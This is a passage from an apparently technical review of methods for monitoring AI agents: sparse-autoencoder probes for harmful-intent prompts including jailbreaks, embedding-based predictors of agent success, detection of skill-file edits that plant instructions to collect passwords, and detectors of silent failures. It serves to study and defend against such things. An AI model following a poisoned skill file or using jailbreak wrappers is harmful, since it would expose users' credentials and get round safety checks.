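In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse features on a question closer to an expert's judgment, whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They added jailbreaks, which are wrappers meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that ask only how many words a dangerous request contains. They trained the classifier heads on 4,046 labelled prompts, so this was not a few-shot test. The unfamiliar test data came from other sources and contained new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

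A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A classifier using only the best single feature could not fit the training prompts. Classifiers using about 20 features fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a classifier with only a few features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

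The researchers suspected that the autoencoders had been trained on too little chat, because their training data was ordinary text formatted as user messages, with no replies from the model. Further training on real chats closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and training new autoencoders entirely on chats worked about as well. Including the prompts used to train the heads made no significant difference. This suggests that an evaluator's autoencoder should be trained on agent logs, but that training on the relevant runs may not be enough for it to learn the relevant features.

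Limiting a head to 20 features could cause a gap even if the autoencoder lost no information. Smith and colleagues therefore also fitted an ordinary linear probe, with no limit on features, to the rebuilt activations x̂. On familiar test data, its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than that of the probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar data the drop was 0.048, or 0.039 after chat training. They infer that the autoencoders discard relevant information. The result fits that explanation, but the probe on x̂ might instead have learned a different pattern that works equally well on familiar prompts. Fitting it to some of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

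The raw-activation probe also benefited from the autoencoder in this experiment. While inspecting the autoencoder's features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the classes responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the raw-activation probe would probably have relied on them too and done worse on unfamiliar data.

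### What a failed sparse head implies

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help. Or it may be, but the autoencoder may represent those concepts poorly or miss some of them. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, so that sparsity does not make the head more likely to use the relevant ones.

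Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in an exchange about the post that these experiments don't test how well an autoencoder decomposes activations, because classifiers on a few features might not generalise better even if the decomposition were perfect. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. How well the classifiers perform matters more to someone choosing an embedding than why they perform that way.

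Experiments with artificial data avoid part of this dispute because the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), another artificial test, the best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting when the true features were active. Linear probes trained on the raw activations reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had plentiful labels, so the difference does not show how well either method would do with only a few.

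Marks sees more promise in letting people decide which features a classifier may use. An expert could read descriptions of the features behind an evaluator's score and remove those that reflect the airline's name or the route, without labelling any more runs. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version on three tasks with shifted test data, using a language model to rank features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature out of eight raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but did not help on the third. The gains were small compared with the losses the shift had caused.

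### Finding distinctions nobody has named

Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that classification is the wrong test. *Position* (2025) accepts that they may be less effective when researchers already know which concept they want, but argues that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts. A builder could compare the features active in runs that experts liked with those active in runs they disliked, and ask the experts to examine the largest differences. If one reflected skipped checks, the experts could label runs by whether checks were skipped and fit a head to the raw activations.

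The question-mark feature is a modest example of such a discovery. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that researchers can find similar flaws in a dataset with a linear probe by looking at the words it scores highest. An autoencoder is more convenient when there are several differences to find, because it has a separate feature for each, while a probe combines them into a single score. Either method can miss a distinction, and an autoencoder is most likely to do so when the behaviour is rare.

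Sparse features can also help when no examples of bad behaviour exist. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* describes an anomaly detector that learns only from safe texts and flags whatever looks different from them. On models with at least eight billion parameters, switching from raw activations to sparse features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. An expert would still have to review what the detector flags, because an unusual run may not be bad.

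### Newer autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs classified slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newest was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains several nested sets of features at once to capture concepts at different levels of detail (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). It reached 0.88 in *SynthSAEBench*, below the probes on raw activations.

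*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders with masking. On a small language model, this raised the accuracy of sparse heads by about two percentage points and considerably improved results on unfamiliar data. Probes on raw activations still performed better.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for sparse autoencoders. Its autoencoder learns to rescale the activations before extracting features, much as whitening does. On SAEBench, it beat earlier autoencoders and raw activations when heads could use only a few features. That limit favours autoencoders, because a single coordinate of a raw activation rarely stands for one concept, and an ordinary linear probe can use all the coordinates. On the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, the gains were marginal.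 Those gains give little support to the paper's claim that improved autoencoders have answered the earlier objections. A builder with a few labelled runs still has no good reason to prefer sparse features to raw activations for a distinction the experts can already name.

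## Predicting an agent's success from frozen text embeddings

A sparse autoencoder needs a language model's activations, which companies rarely release for their best models, but a text encoder needs only the written log. Gill and colleagues tested how well a head on such an encoder can distinguish successful agent runs from failed ones. They used a frozen copy of text-embedding-3-large, OpenAI's general-purpose encoder, which turns a passage into 3,072 numbers. Their study tests the few-shot design without pretraining on agent logs and with automatic pass or fail marks instead of expert labels.

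The runs come from three benchmarks. τ²-bench supplies customer-service tasks like the airline case. BFCLv3, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether an agent calls the right functions over several turns of conversation. In AgentClinic, the agent plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini) attempted each task 50 times.

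### Comparing runs of the same task

General text encoders place passages on similar subjects close together. A log about cancelled flights is usually closer to another log about cancelled flights than to one about seat changes, regardless of how well the agents performed. Gill and colleagues therefore fit a separate head for each task and use it only to rank one model's runs of that task.

In the earlier toy embedding, z = (3T, 0.1E), T is the topic and E is whether the agent checked its work. All runs of one task have the same T, so the topic adds the same constant to each run's score and cannot change their ranking. The head also cannot do better by recognising hard tasks.

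Keeping the model fixed removes another large source of variation. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, embedded the logs of 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. They trained linear classifiers to identify the system, its model family and its harness (the software that runs the model as an agent). They report that these signals dominate the raw embeddings. An evaluator that uses one head for several agents could therefore score a model's style instead of the quality of its work.

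Their remedy is to have a language model summarise each log under six headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code, and to embed the summaries. This made the system, model family and harness harder to identify while retaining information about the task and whether the answer was correct. However, every log requires a call to a language model, and the summary may omit anything the headings don't cover. A heading about how the agent confirmed its changes would make the airline check prominent, but someone would have to think to include that heading.

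Fitting a head to each task also requires labelled runs of that task, including both passes and failures. Gill and colleagues discarded tasks on which every run had the same outcome. Reinforcement learning often produces suitable data because the agent attempts each task many times. An airline's customers rarely make the same request 50 times, so a builder working with real logs would have to decide which requests are similar enough to count as one task.

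### Three kinds of head

For the first two heads, Gill and colleagues join each action's vector to the vector of the observation that followed it, then average the joined vectors over the run. This mean pooling gives 6,144 numbers per run.

The nearest-class-mean head here compares angles instead of distances, and scores a new run z as

s = cos(z, m⁺) − cos(z, m⁻),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of the labelled passes and failures, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A run whose embedding points more nearly in the direction of the passes gets a positive score.

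The second head is a support-vector machine, which compares a new run with individual labelled runs:

s = Σ aᵢ·yᵢ·e^(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Each labelled run moves the score towards its own outcome, and the effect fades with distance at a rate set by γ. Training sets the weights aᵢ to leave a wide margin between the classes. Many weights end up at zero, and the runs with positive weights are the support vectors. The boundary can curve, so this head can also use some distinctions that are not linearly available.

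The third head can preserve some of the order of events. Gill and colleagues cluster similar steps of a task without using labels and replace each step with its cluster number, so a run becomes a sequence such as 4, 4, 7, 2. The linear classifier fastText then uses how often each cluster occurs and, optionally, which clusters follow each other.

The table gives the AUROC within tasks when each head has about 33 labelled runs. The last column shows Precog-RM, an encoder that Gill and colleagues trained only on the outcomes of other tasks.

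| Benchmark and model | Nearest class mean | Support-vector machine | Clusters | Clusters and successive pairs | Precog-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, DeepSeek | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen | 0.862 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3, DeepSeek | 0.787 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
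| BFCLv3, GPT-5-mini | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic, DeepSeek | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic, Qwen | 0.785 | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic, GPT-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.781 |

Excluding Precog-RM, the best head in each row scores between 0.77 and 0.95, so the encoder keeps a good deal of information about outcomes it was never given. Actions alone or observations alone work almost as well as both, and adding the agent's reasoning text did not help in the one condition where Gill and colleagues tried it.

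The support-vector machine beats the nearest-class-mean head in all nine rows, but this doesn't establish that separating the outcomes requires a curved boundary. Directions that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons easily distort a nearest-class-mean head's predictions. Gill and colleagues did not include logistic regression on the same averages, which would be a better test of what a linear classifier can predict from them.

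They also did not compare these heads with a baseline that ignores content, such as the number of steps. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of length, because a run stuck in a loop contains a larger share of repeated calls. Successful and failed coding runs are known to differ in length even within a task, so length could account for part of these scores.

The labels also limit what we can conclude from the results about expert judgment. The airline run passes with or without its lookups, so both versions get the same label, and a head fitted to outcomes isn't trained to separate them, even if their embeddings differ.

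### How Precog-RM works

Precog-RM puts a small trainable network on top of the frozen text encoder. A linear map first shrinks the vector for each action and each observation from 3,072 numbers to 128. A two-layer transformer, a small version of the network inside a language model, then adjusts each vector based on the others in the run. The average of the adjusted vectors is the run's embedding.

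For a new task, the builder labels a few runs and averages their embeddings by class. The two averages are called prototypes. The probability that another run passed is

P(pass) = e^(−d⁺) / (e^(−d⁺) + e^(−d⁻)),

where d⁺ and d⁻ are its distances from the pass and fail prototypes. Suppose the embedding had only two coordinates, with two labelled passes at (2, 0) and (4, 0) and two labelled failures at (0, 3) and (0, 5). The prototypes are then (3, 0) and (0, 4). A new run at (0, 0) lies 3 from the first and 4 from the second, so its probability of having passed is 0.73. Apart from taking the averages, this step involves no fitting.

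Training applies the same procedure to other tasks. In each round, called an episode, the program picks a training task at random, forms prototypes from four passes and four failures, and classifies another four of each. It then adjusts the small network to assign a higher probability to the true outcomes of this second group. If the run at (0, 0) had passed, the adjustment would tend to move it closer to the passes or away from the failures. Gill and colleagues repeat this for 10,000 episodes and test the network on the one-third of tasks they held back.

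### The cost in labels

Precog-RM's advantage is largest when the new task has very few labels. This table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three models, for different numbers of labelled runs per class. "Best other" is the best head fitted only to the new task.

| | Precog-RM, 1 | Precog-RM, 2 | Precog-RM, 8 | Best other, 1 | Best other, 2 | Best other, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.871 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.751 | 0.795 | 0.874 |
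| BFCLv3 | 0.840 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.729 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| AgentClinic | 0.713 | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.651 | 0.702 | 0.765 |

With two labelled runs per class from the new task, Precog-RM does better on τ²-bench than the best other head does with eight, and about equally well on the other two benchmarks.

The saving depends on a large number of labels from other tasks. For τ²-bench, Precog-RM trained on 221 combinations of task and model with 50 runs each, or about 11,000 labelled runs. To measure what this training adds, Gill and colleagues also tested the same network with random weights. With four labelled runs per class, training raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.923 on τ²-bench, from 0.807 to 0.879 on BFCLv3 and from 0.678 to 0.793 on AgentClinic.

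The transformer seems to be essential for this gain. In a smaller experiment on τ²-bench, the full network reached 0.906 after training. A trained linear map followed by averaging, without the transformer, reached 0.803, slightly below the 0.826 of the full network with random weights. The transformer can combine information from several steps before averaging, which a linear map cannot do. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, but Gill and colleagues found a similar drop without the transformer when they trained on all three benchmarks.

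A benchmark can automatically mark 11,000 runs as pass or fail, more than any expert could label. A builder might train Precog-RM on automatic marks and then form prototypes from a few expert labels. Gill and colleagues did not test this approach, and it risks class collapse because the training uses outcome labels.

### Lost order and lost pairings

Averaging discards the order of the steps, and in this set-up it also discards which reply belonged to which action. Suppose an agent calls a cancellation tool and a lookup tool, and one of them returns a bare "OK" while the other returns a bare "error". Write c and l for the embeddings of the two calls, and k and e for those of the two replies. If the lookup failed, the joined vectors are (c, k) and (l, e). If the cancellation failed, they are (c, e) and (l, k). The average is the same in both cases:

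((c + l)/2, (k + e)/2).

Precog-RM has the same limitation. Its network receives the four vectors without their positions, so it can't match a reply to its tool call. It therefore can't tell whether the customer's booking was really cancelled, unless the reply includes the tool's name or the agent's later messages reveal the problem. The cluster method avoids this limitation because it groups each action with its reply.

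Classifiers that use order score highest in one of the nine conditions, BFCLv3 with GPT-5-mini. There, the head that uses successive pairs of clusters reaches 0.948, compared with 0.873 for Precog-RM. Order can explain only part of this difference, although Gill and colleagues attribute the difference to it. Two methods that ignore order also beat Precog-RM, the support-vector machine with 0.927 and the plain cluster counts with 0.913. Adding successive pairs to the cluster counts gains 0.035, less than half of the difference.

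Precog-RM also had less to learn from in this condition. GPT-5-mini had enough passes and failures on only 36 BFCLv3 training tasks, compared with 82 for Qwen and 93 for DeepSeek. Its logs also bundled several function calls into one step, while the other two models' logs listed each call separately.

In the other eight conditions, adding successive pairs raised the AUROC by at most 0.008 and often lowered it. On these benchmarks, the steps an agent took seem to predict success about as well as their order does. These results may be weak evidence of how much order matters when an expert wants to know whether a check came after a change, because that question is directly about order.

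Gill and colleagues also gave Precog-RM the position of each step, and its AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.814 in a single training run. Shuffling the steps at test time barely changed the AUROC (0.811), so the network had not learned to use their order.

Other researchers preserve some order before fitting a head. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) joins the mean and standard deviation of the step embeddings to the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps. The airline runs begin and end the same way, so this would add little beyond a possible difference in the middle step. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) embeds each turn of a conversation together with the turns before it, so the vector for a lookup can reflect an earlier cancellation. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a diagram of which kinds of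 step follow which, instead of using a text-embedding head. Features of that diagram predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94 on held-out runs.

### Training on the wrong benchmark

Precog-RM works less well on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. In the single-run experiment, a network trained on τ²-bench averaged 0.687 on BFCLv3 and AgentClinic. The same network with random weights averaged 0.740, so training made the embedding worse for those benchmarks.

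A larger comparison with three training runs per network gave the same result. Gill and colleagues trained the network on one or two benchmarks and tested it on another, in nine combinations. The trained network scored lower than the untrained one in all nine. For example, after training on BFCLv3 it scored 0.763 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.829 with random weights.

They conclude that training overwrites structure that a random projection preserves. Random weights favour no distinction, while training strengthens the distinctions that separated passes from failures in the training tasks and can weaken the rest. An expert's new question may depend on one of the weakened distinctions. More varied training helps only if it covers the kind of task the builder cares about. A network trained on all three benchmarks scored within 0.015 of the specialised network on each.

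Precog-RM's AUROC falls less when the agent changes than when the benchmark changes. It averaged 0.795 when trained on one model's runs and tested on another's. Training on runs from two other models raised the average to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached when the training data included runs from the tested model.

### Outcomes that the log does not determine

Almost every method scores lowest on AgentClinic, and the embeddings are only part of the reason. A model may reach the right diagnosis with little help from the interview, using medical knowledge from its training that the log doesn't record.

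To find the cases where the interview mattered, Gill and colleagues reran the scenarios with an agent that could not order tests. They could confirm a drop in success rate of more than ten percentage points for only 102 of 379 combinations of scenario and model. They tested the heads only on these, so the low AgentClinic scores come from cases where the log should be most informative.

Gill and colleagues also measured how much chance affects the final diagnosis, which the embeddings leave out because it contains the answer that the benchmark grades. They took runs up to that point and had the same model produce the diagnosis ten more times. If the interview fixed the outcome, the ten attempts would all be right or all be wrong. For the three main models, this happened in only 40 to 61 percent of runs. In 17 to 34 percent of runs, the model was right in three to seven of the ten attempts.

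Even a perfect reader of such an interview could not always predict the result. Gill and colleagues estimate that the best possible AUROC is between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the model. The gap between that value and 1 is the loss 1 − N in the decomposition of error described earlier, and no encoder or head can recover it. The best measured scores are lower still, between 0.78 and 0.87, so this loss doesn't explain the whole shortfall, although the estimates of the best possible AUROC come from a different selection of scenarios.

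The problem may shrink as agents improve. GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer model, was consistently right or consistently wrong in 95 percent of runs, so the best possible AUROC is 0.99.

This uncertainty matters when the head scores unfinished runs. Gill and colleagues trained a version of Precog-RM on partial logs and let it end a run once it was at least 90 percent confident of the outcome. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45 percent of runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for 84 percent of those, so it was somewhat overconfident. On AgentClinic, its predictions were close to chance at every confidence level, though it stopped fewer runs.

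They then used this version to save computation while training an agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks. Ordinary training raised the agent's success rate on new tasks from 20.8 to 35.0 percent. One form of early stopping used 47.3 percent less computation and reached 31.9 percent, losing about a fifth of the improvement. A more cautious form used 10.1 percent less and reached 35.6 percent. Repeated training runs differed by several points, so it is unclear from this comparison whether early stopping harmed the agent.

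### Subtracting "before" from "after"

A builder can also remove shared content by subtracting one embedding from another. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) applied this to skill files, which are text files with instructions for how an agent should do particular jobs. A small edit can add an instruction to collect passwords to a harmless file. Their head scores how much an edit raises or lowers the agent's tendency to seek sensitive data.

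They embed the file before and after the edit, scale both vectors to length one, and subtract the first from the second. They scale the difference to length one, then fit a ridge head to labels between −1 (much more protective of data) and +1 (much more data-seeking). They call the head's weights a trait vector.

To see why subtraction helps, write the embedding of a file as c + t·v + u. Here c is the content that both versions share, t is the strength of the trait, v is the direction that represents it, and u is everything else that the edit can change. Subtracting gives

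(t₂ − t₁)·v + (u₂ − u₁),

and the shared content c has gone.

Suppose an edit to a cancellation file adds an instruction to check the result, and in the toy embedding the original lies at (3, −0.1) and the edited version at (3, 0.1). Subtracting the original from the edited version gives (0, 0.2), or (0, 1) after scaling. The same edit to a file about seat changes also gives (0, 1), and removing the instruction gives (0, −1). A ridge head with a penalty of 1, fitted to four such pairs, puts a weight of 0.8 on the second coordinate and none on the first, so it gets every sign right. In the earlier example, a head fitted without subtraction needed 23 labelled runs at the typical chance correlation.

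Leshin and colleagues tested the method on 68 labelled pairs made from 63 public skill files. They left out one pair at a time, fitted the head to the others and predicted the direction of the omitted edit. The head was right on 62 of the 68 pairs (91.2 percent), and its six mistakes all had scores near zero. A set of keyword rules was right on 63.2 percent. Keyword rules do poorly here because edits that protect passwords and edits that steal them both mention passwords.

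When asked directly about each edit, GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. The embedding method is faster and always gives the same edit the same score. Leshin and colleagues themselves suggest that a language model may be better for irreversible or high-stakes decisions.

The test was also fairly easy, because Leshin and colleagues wrote the edits for the study and made each one clearly increase or decrease the trait. A language model supplied many of the labels, which the researchers then reviewed. They also instructed the encoder to focus on whether the file contains instructions to obtain credentials or private data. This probably made the trait more prominent in the embedding, much as adding a question to a language model's input did for Tillman and Mossing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of subtraction. The labels describe the text of a file, so the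 accuracy doesn't directly measure how an agent behaves after the edit.

Agent runs rarely come in such neat pairs. Two runs of one task differ in wording, length and luck as well as in the behaviour of interest, and subtracting one embedding from the other leaves all these differences in. A builder could instead subtract the average embedding of a task's runs, which takes no labels. Johnson and Helm do this for each task when they compare systems. After this subtraction, one head could learn from labels on many tasks, because the topic no longer separates them.

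However, subtraction also removes any fault that never varies. If the airline agent skips its lookups in every run of a task, the average includes the omission too, so the difference does not show it. New skill files pose a similar problem because they have no earlier version to subtract, and Leshin and colleagues recommend that a person review them.

### Encoders trained on agent logs without labels

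An encoder pretrained on agent logs might make such faults easier to find than a general text encoder does. Several groups have trained models on these logs with few or no labels, but none seems to have used a handful of expert judgments to fit a head on top of these models.

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on logs from systems of several cooperating agents. One reconstructs operational measurements such as running time and word counts, another reconstructs embeddings of the agents' text, and a third combines the two. A large reconstruction error marks a run as unusual. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't directly model verification failures, which may show up only as changes in measurements such as the amount of text. The airline agent's skipped lookups are verification failures.

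Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, look for the steps that caused a failure. They represent each step by a language model's activations and train a small network to reconstruct the sequence of activations in 100 successful runs. For a failed run, the score of step t is

‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²,

where h_t is the actual activation and ĥ_t the reconstruction. Steps with high scores are the suspects. The method needs no labels for individual steps and is 200 to 5,000 times faster than asking a language model. Yeh and colleagues report F1 gains over language-model judges of 20 percent on familiar kinds of task and 7 percent on unfamiliar ones.

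The method needs to know which runs succeeded, and relying on this information could teach the network the wrong standard. If the training set contains many airline runs that skip the lookups, the network will learn to reconstruct those runs well, and a skipped lookup will appear normal.

Finding the faulty step may also be harder than predicting the outcome. *ReCast* (2026) found that neither general text embeddings nor language-model activations clearly separated the steps that caused a failure from other steps. Training another network on a purpose-built dataset improved the separation, so the method still needs task-specific training data.

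Two contrastive encoders come closer to the missing half of the design. *Universal Retrieval for Multimodal Trajectory Modeling* (2025) cuts runs of agents that operate websites and apps into more than 700,000 matching pairs, such as an earlier and a later part of one run, and trains an encoder to find one from the other. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) trains an encoder to match an agent's current state and action with a later state from the same run, then uses it to estimate empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The spectral account suggests that this second kind of pairing would preserve an action with a lasting effect, such as a cancellation. It might not preserve a lookup, which changes nothing in the airline's database.

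## Silent failures in customer-service logs

The airline agent that skips its lookups still gets full marks on the benchmark. Agents can also fail in ways that a reader could mistake for good work. In one run, a customer needs to change an airline reservation. The agent fetches the customer's details, then politely transfers the customer to a human without changing anything. Naagarajan and Streif call this a silent failure because the agent doesn't reach the goal, yet it raises no error and answers fluently.

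SILENT-Bench is a collection of customer-service runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench uses a language model to play the customer and scores each run by the final state of the company's database. The largest set in SILENT-Bench contains 660 airline and retail runs by one agent model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only 64 of them succeeded.

Like a few-shot evaluator, the detector uses a frozen encoder (the agent's own language model) and needs only a few dozen labelled runs. But those runs are all successes, their labels come from the benchmark rather than an expert, and the encoder was not pretrained on agent logs.

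### Distance from successful runs

The detector compares each step of a new run with the steps of the 64 successes, which Naagarajan and Streif call trusted runs. Let h_t be the model's final-layer activation just before it acts at step t. The step's distance from normal is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the trusted steps, and d is the number of coordinates (4,096 for this model). The subtraction and division apply to each coordinate separately. The square of z_t is then the average squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Over the trusted steps this average is 1, so a value well above 1 marks an unusual step.

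Suppose a step has two coordinates, with means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. A step at (15, 0.3) is one standard deviation from the mean on the first and three on the second, so z_t is √((1 + 9)/2), or 2.24. Without dividing by the standard deviations, the second coordinate would hardly count, because its deviation of 0.3 is tiny next to the first's 5. This division is a mild form of whitening that rescales the coordinates but leaves their correlations unchanged.

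With thousands of coordinates, the distance responds mainly to shifts in many of them at once. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is ten standard deviations from its mean and the rest are typical, z_t rises only from 1 to 1.01. A linear head could learn to use that single coordinate, but the distance gives it no special weight.

A run's score is its highest z_t. When Naagarajan and Streif score a successful run, they recompute μ and σ without it, because including it would make the run look more normal than it is.

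For comparison, they embedded the agent's side of each conversation with a small general-purpose text encoder and measured how far each embedding was from the average for successful conversations. They also asked another language model, Mistral-Small-24B, whether each run had failed. The table gives the AUROC for telling failures from successes.

| Signal | All runs | Length effect removed | Airline | Retail |
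|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations | 0.787 | 0.679 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | – | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | – | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.543 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | – | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The activations score highest in every column. On all runs together, their lead over both transcript length and the text embedding is statistically significant in tests that Naagarajan and Streif specified in advance.

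### How much of the score is length

Failed airline runs tend to be long, while failed retail runs are slightly shorter than successful ones. To remove the effect of length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each score from the logarithm of the transcript's length, then ranked runs by the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The figure for the activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so length accounts for a good part, but not all, of their apparent ability to separate failed runs from successful ones.

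Step count is a stronger content-blind baseline than transcript length, but the planned tests did not include it. On airline runs it scores 0.769, about the same as the activations. The scoring rule may give longer runs higher scores, since each extra step is another chance of a high z_t. If every step independently had a 5 percent chance of exceeding some threshold, a run of five steps would exceed it 23 percent of the time and a run of ten steps 40 percent. Retail runs give better evidence that the activations contain information beyond step count, because step count scores only 0.585 there.

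Another reason the figures for all runs together are hard to interpret is that most successes are airline runs and most failures are retail runs. As a result, 61 percent of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compare an airline run with a retail one. This may be why the text embedding scores lower on the pooled runs than in either domain. Within domains, the gap between the text embedding and the activations is 0.09 for airline and 0.18 for retail, and neither gap would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests in the study.

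Even the figures for each domain mix easy and hard tasks, because the 200 airline runs are repeated attempts at 50 tasks. Unlike Gill and colleagues, Naagarajan and Streif don't rank runs within a task.

### Failures without tool errors

Many of the failed runs include a tool call that returned an error, even though the agent carried on smoothly afterwards. Excluding these runs makes the test harder and closer to what most people would mean by silent. This left 73 failures to compare with 62 successes, drawn from a partly different set of runs. The activations scored 0.624 (95 percent interval 0.523 to 0.720) and the text embedding 0.582 (0.481 to 0.679). Only the activations' interval excludes chance, but the two intervals overlap too much to establish which signal is better.

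The text embedding and the activations catch different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange an order using the made-up number #W0000000. The call looked like any other exchange request, so the text embedding missed it, but the activations were unusual. The text embedding did better on runs in which the agent immediately transferred the customer. These runs have distinctive wording but only one step in which the activations could deviate.

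The judge did worse than either signal. It labelled 99 percent of the runs as failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked runs by the probability it assigned to failure. The judge could not inspect the database, and a polite transfer can end a successful run as well as a failed one, because some τ-bench tasks require no database change. Naagarajan and Streif tried one modest model with one prompt, so a better judge may well exist, but they cite a study on τ²-bench in which none of five judges with five prompts exceeded 0.65.

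### A different customer

The most revealing experiment changed the model that played the customer. The agent stayed the same and always chose its most probable next word. It succeeded in 21 of 165 runs with GPT-4o as the customer and 13 of 150 with Qwen2.5-32B.

| Signal | GPT-4o as customer | Qwen2.5-32B as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.805 | 0.547 |
| Activations, highest step | 0.781 | 0.810 |
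| Activations, average step | 0.762 | 0.651 |
| Activations, last step | 0.710 | 0.596 |

A change in the customer's style, which is a surface feature, was enough to drop the text embedding from slightly ahead of the activations to nearly chance. The embedding covers only the agent's turns, so the customer's words can't have affected it directly. They may have changed how the agent phrased its replies, or which conversations went well. In either case, a builder who tested a text-based evaluator on simulated customers could get a very different result with real ones.

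Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the activations have no such dependence. Their main scoring rule, the highest step, was chosen in advance and supports this. The other two rows come from a separate comparison of scoring rules, in which the activations' score drops by about 0.11 when the customer changes. With so few successes, both this drop and the stability of the highest-step score could be due to chance.

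The sharp drop in the text embedding's score may also be less general than it looks. On airline runs alone, the embedding scored 0.745 with Qwen as the customer and about 0.77 with GPT-4o, under slightly more lenient scoring. Most of the drop must therefore come from the retail runs and from comparisons between the two domains. The retail runs included five successes in the first set and apparently only four in the second.

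The text encoder produced a single vector for the whole conversation, while the activations kept a separate vector for each step, so the comparison doesn't only test text against activations. Embedding each turn separately and taking the highest distance would be a fairer test.

The evidence from other agents is mixed. On 50 airline runs by Mistral-Small-24B, the text embedding scored 0.71 and the activations 0.64, with wide intervals. On arithmetic and financial questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, the activations beat the text embedding in six of seven comparisons across four models. In the largest comparison, with 1,319 runs, the activations scored 0.733 and the text embedding 0.579. These results make it more likely that activations contain information about failure that a small text encoder lacks, but the question tasks have no customer, so they can't test the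 effect of changing the customer.

### Whether labelled failures help

A builder who has both successes and failures could train an ordinary classifier on them. Naagarajan and Streif tried this on the 165 runs with GPT-4o as the customer, using logistic regression on activations averaged over each run. This supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.793, below the 0.842 they list for distance from trusted runs. They attribute the gap to fitting 4,096 weights with only 21 successes.

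The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 0.842 comes from a version in which each success helps to define the reference it is scored against, while the probe was tested on runs left out of its training. When each success is left out of its own reference, the distance scores 0.781, about level with the probe. The 144 labelled failures therefore added very little, which is useful to know when labels are expensive.

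The distance also works with few successful runs. In the more lenient version, reducing the trusted set from 21 runs to 5 kept the AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, and three runs gave 0.80. When 30 percent of the trusted set was failures included by mistake, the AUROC stayed at 0.849 for the activations but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for the text embedding. Naagarajan and Streif explain that most steps of a failed run are normal, so failed runs barely affect the averages over steps. This suggests that the reference describes ordinary steps rather than success in particular. If so, the detector would miss habitual faults.

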